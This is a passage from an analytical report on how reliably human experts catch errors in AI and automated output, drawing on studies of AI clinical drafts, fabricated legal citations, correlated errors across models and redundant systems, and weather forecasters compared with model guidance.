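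Heavy editing may instead mean that the drafts weren't much help. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and found that AI-written replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the drug might require a change of diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

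That doctor caught an omission by thinking about the patient, which took more effort than approving the draft. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, said that editing three quarters of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. A busy doctor who notices this will probably start discarding long drafts unread. Doctors would then use even fewer drafts, without checking them any more carefully.

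### Visit notes and discharge summaries

*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 analysis of official guidance, found that regulators have made the clinician's review the main protection against errors in AI-drafted notes. That review works only if doctors actually do it and are good at it. *From authoring to editing*, also from October 2026, points out that the published evidence on AI scribes doesn't show either, because most studies measure how much time and effort the tools save.

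Few studies have examined which AI errors remain after a doctor edits the text, and their results are mixed. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six doctors edited AI drafts of discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. This is the best result among these studies, but it is based on a single error.

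The same audit found six omissions. Of 36 notes that the doctors had written by hand for the same patients, 21 left out the same item. The researchers took this to mean that the items weren't very important. It may also mean that doctors forget the same things with or without an AI, which would make it hard for them to notice when an AI leaves those things out.

Summaries of hospital stays gave a less encouraging result. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), junior doctors edited summaries written by an AI and by other doctors. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI summaries. Senior doctors then rated the edited AI summaries as more complete, but as containing more invented content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the invented content was minor, such as events in the wrong order. Fewer edits could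 mean that the AI wrote better drafts, that the editors missed more errors, or both.

Estimates of how many errors doctors overlook depend heavily on who does the counting. *One note in three* cites a 2026 comparison by an AI vendor, covering 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians reviewing the AI's notes without help found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer's findings were all real and included everything the clinicians found, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. Some of its findings were probably false or trivial, so the true share is likely lower.

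Doctors may be no worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues note that in Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of each kind. The experiment included only four errors in total, so it could easily have missed a difference. The patient's message was also short and came with the draft, which made omissions easier to find than in a note of a long conversation.

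People catch somewhat more errors when they can see the original. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which clinicians who read notes alongside the source document found 50.4% of the omissions. They also cite a test in which 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual results ranging from 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because it often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense.

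This evidence doesn't settle whether AI drafts make the final notes better or worse, because doctors also make errors in notes they write themselves. An AI-run audit by Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. However, the audit's standard was stricter than ordinary practice, and no human confirmed the discrepancies. A Veterans Health Administration study published in April 2026 used recordings of five standard consultations to compare notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 clinicians (UW Medicine, 2026). But there the AI notes did worse, scoring up to 23 points lower on a 50-point quality scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Nobody had edited the AI notes, so the study shows how much correction is left to doctors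 but not how well they do it.

### Disagreeing with an AI and acting on it

An expert can recognise that an AI is wrong without acting on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured recognition and action separately, using an AI system based on Gemini 3 Flash that scores teaching videos and explains its scores in writing. Twelve people in Taiwan with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings.

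The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors, all of which an expert could detect from the video alone. In the instructions, the researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but didn't mention the tampering.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They disagreed with 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four, which is the difference between the worst and best possible scores. They may have missed errors partly because teaching quality is a matter of opinion, as their own first ratings agreed only moderately with one another. The researchers also counted a neutral response as a miss.

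Even with false alarms at 10%, overruling the AI at every disagreement would have reduced total errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. This assumes that whenever the experts overruled a correct score, they replaced it with a wrong one.

The experts seldom changed their ratings. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Of the revisions after a planted error, 17% moved toward the false score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. The AI's errors therefore had very little effect on the ratings, even though the experts did not challenge most of them.

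Recording their own ratings first protected the experts. A doctor with an AI-drafted note usually has no version of their own to use instead, and the draft goes into the record unless the doctor changes it. Under that arrangement, the 56% of errors that the experts did not object to would have remained.

### Legal filings

When lawyers use AI, made-up court cases are an unusually easy error to check. They won't appear in a legal database, so anyone who searches for one will probably notice. Yet in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. Williams, who works for the New York courts, cites a database that had logged more than 2,293 incidents by July 2026.

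In terms of the four steps, nearly all of these are failures of *s*. A source that would have revealed the error existed, and the conflict would have been easy to notice and resolve, but nobody opened the source before filing. Other legal errors take more work to find. A lawyer has to read the decision to discover that an AI has misstated what the court decided, and has to redo the research to discover that it has overlooked a binding precedent.

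The incident counts include people who represent themselves and leave out every fabrication that a lawyer removed before filing, so they don't show how often lawyers catch fabricated citations. The counts could have increased even if lawyers were checking more carefully, because more court filings appear to contain AI-written text. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

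Courts have responded by requiring review. Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, anyone who files AI-assisted documents must "carefully review" them and make sure they contain no fabricated material. Their signature certifies that they have done so. Williams argues that lawyers can't judge how much review a tool needs without knowing how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Studies have measured how often some legal tools fail, but not the other two factors.

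### Advisers backed by an organisation

People may check less when an AI comes from an organisation they trust. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to such tools, including airline chatbots, medical assistants and systems that answer employees' questions. Most participants were members of the public, so the review is more informative about customers than about experts.

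Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding out what was wrong. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. If a warning label makes people rely less on a chatbot, measuring reliance alone can't show whether they looked anything up or just became more suspicious of every answer, including the correct ones.

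General warnings seem to have little effect. In one trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not make them less influenced by the AI's specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tried it.

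Having a correct source available can help very little, as a 2024 Canadian case shows. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct version was on another page of the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. In cases about fabricated citations, by contrast, courts have held the lawyer responsible for failing to verify what the AI wrote.

Blanchard and colleagues found no conclusive evidence on whether an organisation's backing makes people check less than they would with an ordinary search engine. For experts, the backing often comes from their own employer. New York's court system approves AI tools for its judges and staff, but Williams notes that approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A law clerk who sees a tool on the approved list could easily assume somebody has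 tested its legal research.

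## When several sources share the same error

A law clerk who checks an AI's false claim against another source will miss the error if that source contains it too. Most of the experiments described so far supplied a source that was always right, so *a*, the chance that an available source would reveal the error, was 1. Outside the laboratory, the other source can also be wrong, and it helps only to the extent that it errs on different cases from the AI. A common-cause error is a single fault that makes several sources wrong together.

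### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both, because the second check catches nothing the first missed.

Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety have had equations for the cases in between since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published a handbook of human reliability. The equations cover consecutive actions by plant operators, where failing at one can make failure at the next more likely. Yang and Park (2026) reproduce them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table, *m* is the share of errors that the second check would miss on its own, and the formula gives the second check's chance of missing an error that got past the first. The last two columns multiply that chance by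 the first check's miss rate.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check misses it too | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 1.45% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + m)/2 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 1% |

Dependence between checks matters more when the checks are good. Moderate dependence roughly doubles the joint miss rate if each check misses 10% of errors, but multiplies it by 15 if each misses 1%.

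Each formula is a weighted average of complete dependence and no dependence, with a weight of 5%, 14% or 50% on complete dependence. Moderate dependence can be read as meaning that the second check has no chance of catching about one in seven of the errors the first missed. If further checks have the same blind spot, adding them will not bring the joint miss rate below about 1.4%.

These weights are engineering conventions. Yang and Park point out that they have no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park's own first estimates, from students starting up a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% for the eight pairs of actions they list. But each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and a pair with no joint failures, which would have given an estimate of zero, doesn't appear in the list. The equations help show how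 quickly the benefit of a second check shrinks, but they can't predict how much any particular pair of checks will miss.

A source's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how many of the machine's errors it will reveal. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 claims and 50 are wrong. A textbook is wrong on only 20 of the 1,000, but all 20 are among the machine's 50, and it gives the same wrong answers. Checking against the textbook can therefore reveal only 30 of the machine's errors. A database is wrong on 100 of the claims, but these are scattered at random, so only about five are among the machine's 50. Checking against the database can reveal the other 45 or so, even though it has five times as many errors as the textbook.

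The database also contradicts the machine on about 95 correct claims. An expert who resolves many of those conflicts wrongly will introduce more errors than the database helps to fix.

### Programs and engines that failed together

N-version programming is the software equivalent of consulting several sources. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs also fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every program on a million random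 test cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently (roughly 126, working back from the published test statistic). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

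Copying between classmates is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because those found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other programs.

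About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Editors and spellcheckers could have a similar effect on text. If they remove the odd errors early, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that most people, including the writers of most sources, find plausible.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification. They varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the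 specification.

Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a trio that took a majority vote. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on less than one of the million tests. A second or third opinion can therefore help even when sources share errors, but multiplying their error rates can underestimate the remaining errors more than a hundredfold.

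Aviation relies heavily on that multiplication. Nobody can test an aircraft part for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its backups. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that these calculations overstate safety, partly because the backups are never fully independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that, for software, experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

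In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the aircraft descended below the cloud. Downer reports that the industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. This should worry anyone who relies on cross-checks, because people who believe their sources can't all fail together have a reason to dismiss evidence of such a failure.

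Engineers try to avoid shared faults by building backups to different designs. On the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in June 1996, the backup guidance computer was identical to the main one, and both shut down when their software generated a number too big to handle. Even different designs can share an operator or a maintenance crew. On one Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the seals out of every oil line. Downer cites experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would have been if their failures were independent.

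Engineers can also give each backup a different input. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a fault in the pressure sensor has no effect on the radar. A storm can still disturb several instruments at once, but this engineering idea carries over best to checking text. Two documents that rest on different observations are a better check on each other than two that describe the same observation in different words.

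The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. The designer Don Norman summarised the reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Extra safeguards can share the same faults, people may do less when others share the job, and they may take more risks because they feel safer. Similarly, a reader who would doubt a claim in one document may well act on it after seeing three documents agree. If all three have the same origin, the extra reading has only made the reader more confident.

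### Copies, shared records and similar models

Suppose an AI scribe invents a physical examination in its note of a telephone call, as two of three commercial scribes did in the audit described earlier, and the doctor approves the note. A referral letter repeats the finding, and a hospital summary copies it from the letter. A year later, an AI summary of the patient's record mentions the examination. A careful doctor checks it against all three documents and finds no conflict. In the formula, *s* is 1 and *a* is zero. Even if somebody has since corrected the original note, the doctor will find two documents that support the examination and one that contradicts it.

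Sources can also share an error without anyone copying text. If a patient is allergic to penicillin but the allergy list omits it, software that relies on the list won't warn about penicillin, and an AI summary of the same record won't mention the allergy. The doctor may take the missing warning as confirmation of the summary, but both depend on the same incomplete list. Weather models can likewise share errors when they start from the same observations.

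On the web, a reader often can't tell which text came first. If a website publishes a chatbot's mistake, anyone who searches for the claim will find a page that supports it, and a later model may learn the mistake from that page. Counting the pages that make the same claim is therefore a weak test of whether it's true, unless some of them cite a source.

Asking another AI can reveal an error only if the two models give different answers. Even if both answers are wrong, the disagreement shows that there is an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

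| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes two leading models less useful as checks on each other, although more accurate models also make fewer errors.

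These figures probably overstate the problem for open-ended text, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and some are more tempting than others. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that answer correctly will also count as sharing an error. But the percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens.

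Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI models are wrong on the same questions. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The published accuracy for unanimous verdicts implies that all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those pairs, so someone comparing their answers would have seen complete agreement.

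A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

Here *k* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, far short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would have given.

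People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, and the models shared a tendency to see contradictions where most people saw none. Part of the shared error may therefore come from reading the word "contradiction" more strictly than people do. Models' errors may overlap less on plain facts such as dates. Still, a second panel, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), gave a broadly similar result, with ten AI judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so switching to another model reduced the overlap but did not remove it.

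### A second model as proofreader

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested error-finding on 30 Korean texts (short programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Song compared reviews by other models with reviews by the same Claude model, which no longer had access to the earlier conversation. In the main comparison, one review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (57%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (43%).

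The two models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found (63%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). Its overall rate was 43%, so if its misses had been independent of Claude's, it would have found about 40 of those 94, and the pair would have found 96 errors in total instead of 85.

The mixed pair's advantage may also have little to do with using two different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, and the gap was too small to rule out chance, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better proofreader. Most of the same-model reviews were in English, but the scoring software compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. The 57% was also among the best results for the pairs of runs that Song compared, in which mixed pairs found 45% to 57%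 of the errors and same-model pairs found 30% to 43%.

In either case, at least four errors in ten got past two reviews. About 70% of the problems each reviewer raised matched no planted error, although some may have been real mistakes the model had made on its own. A person would have to check every reported problem, and each false alarm could lead them to spoil correct text.

### Counting the same evidence twice

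People who know that two sources overlap still have to allow for it. Correlation neglect means counting related evidence as if it were independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 90% of the time supports it. The odds that the claim is true are then 9 to 1. A second, independent source of the same quality raises them to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the second source copied the first, the odds are still 9 to 1, and a reader who treats the two as independent will think the chance of error is about 1% when it is 10%.

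Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) looked for this mistake in 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave the probability of each of several conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In one version of the experiment, they read each patient's X-ray under all four arrangements, with at least two weeks between readings to help them forget the AI's answer. The study used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct diagnosis.

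The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve their diagnoses.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions. In the version that fitted best, radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. According to the researchers' analysis, this double counting could have made the AI harmful, but too little weight alone could not, since even a small amount of good advice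 helps.

For example, a radiologist sees a shadow on the lung and estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the AI also estimates 70%. If the chance was 50% before either assessed the scan, two independent estimates of 70% would combine to about 84%. But if the AI relied only on the same shadow, its estimate adds no information, and the probability should stay at 70%.

The radiologists could have realised this, because the instructions told them that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to pass a comprehension test before they started. Knowing where a source gets its information evidently doesn't ensure that people discount it correctly.

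Double counting is an inference from the fitted model, since nobody observed the radiologists' reasoning directly. The five specialists who set the standard read the same X-rays as the radiologists, so if an image misled everyone, their shared wrong diagnosis would have counted as correct. The specialists also had the clinical histories, which may explain some of the benefit of showing those histories to the radiologists.

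Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two opinions properly. For anyone who still uses both, the results suggest spending time on the patient's history before relying on the AI's agreement about the image.

### Testing whether a source is independent

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg of a drug and tells the patient the dose during the consultation. An AI scribe transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and its draft letter to the patient's family doctor gives the dose as 50 mg. The doctor wants to check the letter against another source and can ask four questions about each option.

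1. Where did it get its information? The medication list in the visit note also gives 50 mg, but the scribe filled it in from the same transcript, so the match means nothing. The electronic prescription is a better check, because the doctor typed the dose into it directly.
2. Would the same fault have affected it? A different AI model that reads the transcript will find "fifty" there, however good it is. If it works from the recording instead, it may hear "fifteen", although a mumbled word could defeat both systems.
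3. Would it look different if the letter were wrong? A drug reference helps only if 50 mg is outside the normal range. If patients commonly take either dose, the reference is compatible with both and can't settle the matter.
4. How often did it expose the machine's past mistakes? A clinic can answer this by taking, say, 20 known dose errors and looking each one up. If the prescriptions revealed 18 of them, *a* is about 0.9 for this kind of error. The general accuracy of the prescription system wouldn't give the clinic that number.

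The answers hold only for the error the doctor is checking for. If the doctor had typed 50 mg into the prescription by mistake, the prescription and the pharmacy's dispensing record would both match the letter.

| Source | Scribe misheard the dose | Doctor typed the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Medication list from the same transcript | Repeats the error | Shows the intended 15 mg, if the scribe heard correctly |
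| Electronic prescription | Shows 15 mg | Repeats the error |
| Pharmacy's dispensing record | Shows 15 mg | Repeats the error |
| Recording of the consultation | Shows 15 mg | Shows 15 mg |
| Drug reference | Helps only if 50 mg is unusual | Helps only if 50 mg is unusual |

The recording exposes both faults because the doctor said the right dose aloud. If the doctor had believed 50 mg was correct, the recording would contain the error too. Only a source that didn't depend on the doctor, such as the drug reference or a pharmacist's judgement, could then have revealed it.

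## Weather forecasters, who compare many sources every day

Weather forecasting should be a favourable case for the idea that experts with several sources catch a machine's errors. Forecasters routinely compare computer models, radar, satellite images, ground observations and colleagues' opinions, so *s*, the chance that they open a second source, is close to 1. Conflicts are easy to notice, because two models may give 68°F and 76°F for the same town on the same afternoon. Forecasters also learn within hours or days which model was closer, and they do so hundreds of times a year.

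The hard step is deciding which model to believe when two disagree. A forecaster can't look up tomorrow's temperature the way a doctor can look up the dose on a prescription, so the decision depends on the forecaster's judgment.

Forecasters call the computer output they receive "guidance." Some of it comes straight from weather models, which calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Another kind, model output statistics (MOS), corrects a model's output based on how its past forecasts compared with the actual weather. If a model's temperature forecasts for a town have usually been too low, MOS raises them. US forecasters have worked with MOS since the 1970s, so researchers can compare decades of human and machine forecasts for the same places and days. All the comparisons below predate today's AI weather models.

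### Better than any one source, but not than their average

A skill score measures a forecast's accuracy against that of a standard forecast, as EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* explains. The standard can be something as simple as the average temperature for the time of year. To find out whether people add anything, researchers use the guidance as the standard:

**skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error / guidance's average error)**

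If the guidance is off by 4 degrees on average and the forecaster by 3, the forecaster's skill is 25%. A negative score means the forecaster's changes increased the average error.

Researchers often use the Brier score to grade forecasts of the chance of rain. They count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, then average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

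In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared official forecasts for 30 US cities with model output statistics (MOS) from four models and with a simple average of the four. The forecasts were made from July to early November 2003 and covered the next two days. Days of large change are those when the temperature rose or fell by at least 10°F from the day before.

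| | Temperature error, all days | Temperature error, days of large change | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecasts | 2.35°F | 3.64°F | 0.094 |
| Average of four MOS forecasts | 2.29°F | 3.48°F | 0.090 |
| Best single MOS forecast | 2.56°F | 3.63°F | 0.093 |
| Worst single MOS forecast | 2.68°F | 4.18°F | 0.101 |

The forecasters' skill at predicting temperature was about 8% relative to the best single MOS forecast and about −3% relative to the average of the four. Comparing sources had apparently helped them, since they did better than each individual source, but a program that simply averaged the sources did slightly better than the forecasters. Averaging works because the models' errors partly cancel out, and a forecaster who picks the most convincing model loses some of that benefit.

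The forecasters' errors also resembled those in the guidance. Both the official forecasts and the MOS guidance were slightly too cool in summer and too warm in autumn, though the official forecasts were a little less biased each time. Baars and colleagues inferred that forecasters relied heavily on MOS and knew about its seasonal faults. If so, the forecasters knew the direction of the error but didn't correct enough for it.

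In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (2005), Baars and Mass extended the comparison to a full year at 29 locations and included an average of three MOS forecasts. This average matched or beat the official forecasts at nearly every location, and an average that gave more weight to the models with better records did better still. Human forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

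The two studies singled out different days, which may explain why this last result seems to conflict with the pilot study. In the pilot study, the forecasters fell further behind on days when the weather changed a lot from the day before. Weather can be far from normal without such a change, as on the fifth day of a heat wave. The pilot study also included no winter weather.

### Ordinary days and large errors

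Average errors can hide the cases that matter most. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, argues that a forecaster can add little to a temperature forecast that is off by 5°F or less, except perhaps near freezing. It estimates that a forecaster who makes 730 temperature forecasts a year has a chance to make a big difference in perhaps 14 of them.

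If a forecaster spots all 14 and improves each by 10°F, the average error over the year falls by only about 0.19°F (140/730). If the forecaster also adjusts the other 716 forecasts and makes them worse by an average of 0.2°F, that cancels the gain, although the public would probably still prefer this forecaster to one who missed all 14.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compares the small and large changes that the centre's forecasters made to MOS temperatures. The centre issues national forecasts for the United States. In 2012, the forecasters' small changes to MOS maximum temperatures for days four to seven reduced the error by about 5%. Their rare changes of 8°F or more reduced it by about 15% on average. These large changes were usually in the right direction, which suggests that the forecasters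 could recognise some of the days when MOS was badly wrong.

These figures cover only the forecasts that people changed. If MOS was 12°F too warm and the forecaster left its forecast unchanged, the case doesn't count against the forecaster. Studies that judge only the drug alerts doctors override have a similar gap. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would have to count how many of all MOS's large errors the forecasters corrected.

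The centre's results for rain depended on what the researchers compared them with. They used the threat score, which divides correct forecasts of an event by correct forecasts plus missed events and false alarms. The Global Forecast System (GFS), a US model, scored 0.25 in 2012 for first-day forecasts of an inch of rain, so it had three misses or false alarms for every correct forecast. The table includes the centre's main temperature results.

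| Forecast | Guidance | How people compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 inch of rain in 24 hours, day 1 | Two US models, over two decades | Threat score 20–40% higher |
| 1 inch of rain in 24 hours, day 1 | European model, 2008–12 | Threat score 5–15% higher |
| 1 inch of rain in 24 hours, days 1 and 3 | Corrected combination of many models, 2012 | No significant difference |
| 3 inches of rain in 24 hours, day 1 | European model, 2011 and 2012 | Significantly better |
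| 3 inches of rain in 24 hours, day 3 | All leading guidance, 2011 and 2012 | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature, days 3, 5 and 7 | MOS from 8 hours earlier, 2007–12 | Error 7–9% lower |
| Maximum temperature, days 5–7 | Corrected average of many European model runs, 2012 | Significantly worse |

Again, forecasters beat individual models but did no better than the best automatic combination of models. For heavy rain, their advantage over individual models disappeared by the third day of the forecast, probably because their extra evidence, such as radar and surface observations, is most useful for the next few hours.

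The forecasters had newer observations than some of the models they beat, which complicates these comparisons. The overnight rain forecasts came out five hours after the GFS and three hours after the European model. But newer information can't explain why the centre's forecasters also did 4–5% better on maximum temperature than a version of MOS that came out four hours after their own forecast.

Novak and colleagues examined only two kinds of forecast, and their comparison of human forecasts with the best guidance covers two years. That comparison is still the relevant one for a forecaster who can issue the best guidance unchanged. The researchers concluded that it was premature to claim that people were superior.

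### Faults that forecasters caught and introduced

*The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) compared local forecasts with automated MOS forecasts at about 80 US stations over three decades. Both became more accurate, and MOS nearly caught up with the forecasters on the first two days. In the warm season of 2007, the GFS weather model mishandled the flow of heat between the ground and the air, and MOS forecasts of the first night's minimum temperature got worse. The local forecasts apparently did not, so the forecasters seem to have caught the error.

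Because this fault lasted for months, forecasters could learn from one night's mistake and correct for it the next, which they could not have done with a fault that occurred only once.

The same study shows how a check can add errors. Forecasters edited the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and local software recalculated the hourly temperatures to match. The resulting hourly forecasts compared poorly with MOS, and Ruth and colleagues think the recalculation was the likely cause. A forecaster who improved two numbers could therefore have made many others worse without looking at them.

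The value people added also varied greatly from place to place. For maximum temperatures one to three days ahead, the best local office, in the central plains, improved on MOS by 26%, while one in the mountainous West did 31% worse. Part of the western result comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. MOS predicts the temperature at a weather station, but the official forecast covers a grid of points 5 km apart, and in the mountains the nearest point may be at a different height than the station.

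### A top forecaster against a crude rule

In 2001 Canada's storm prediction centre for the Prairies stopped letting people edit its automated forecasts for days three to five. Many of its meteorologists were sure they could do better. The centre offered to score anyone's proposed changes, but nobody took up the offer for more than three years. Carlsen, who had the centre's best forecasting scores in 2004, did so for ten weeks that autumn, and describes the results with Purcell, a colleague at the centre.

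For five cities, Carlsen compared the automated forecast with several weather models and with forecasts from private firms, then changed it where that seemed justified. The centre also tested a rule that used no meteorology. The rule routinely made the forecast one or two categories cloudier on a five-category scale, and it raised the daytime high whenever the forecast high and low were less than nine degrees apart.

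| | Carlsen's changes | Share that helped | Effect on error | Effect of the rule on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 310 | 82% | −57% | −54% |
| Temperature | 102 | 71% | −6% | −18% |
| Precipitation | 75 | 36% | +7% | +1% |
| Total, including wind | 495 | 72% | −4% | −9% |

Nearly three quarters of Carlsen's changes helped, yet the total error fell by only 4%. Most of the helpful changes were to cloud forecasts, which the public cared about least in the survey that the centre used to weight its scores. The changes to precipitation, which the public cared about most, usually made the forecast worse. An employer who counted successful overrides would have greatly overestimated their benefit. A hospital might make the same mistake if it relied on the share of drug alerts that doctors appropriately override.

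Carlsen generally kept an automated temperature forecast if it was within three degrees of the average of all the sources, including the automated forecast itself. Many of the forecasts left unchanged for reasons like this were badly wrong, and Purcell and Carlsen concluded that agreement among the sources did not imply accuracy. The experiment covered only one forecaster and one season, so it can't show how meteorologists in general would have done. But it took place in autumn, when automated forecasts for the region are least accurate, and this should have favoured the human forecaster.

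### When more information helps

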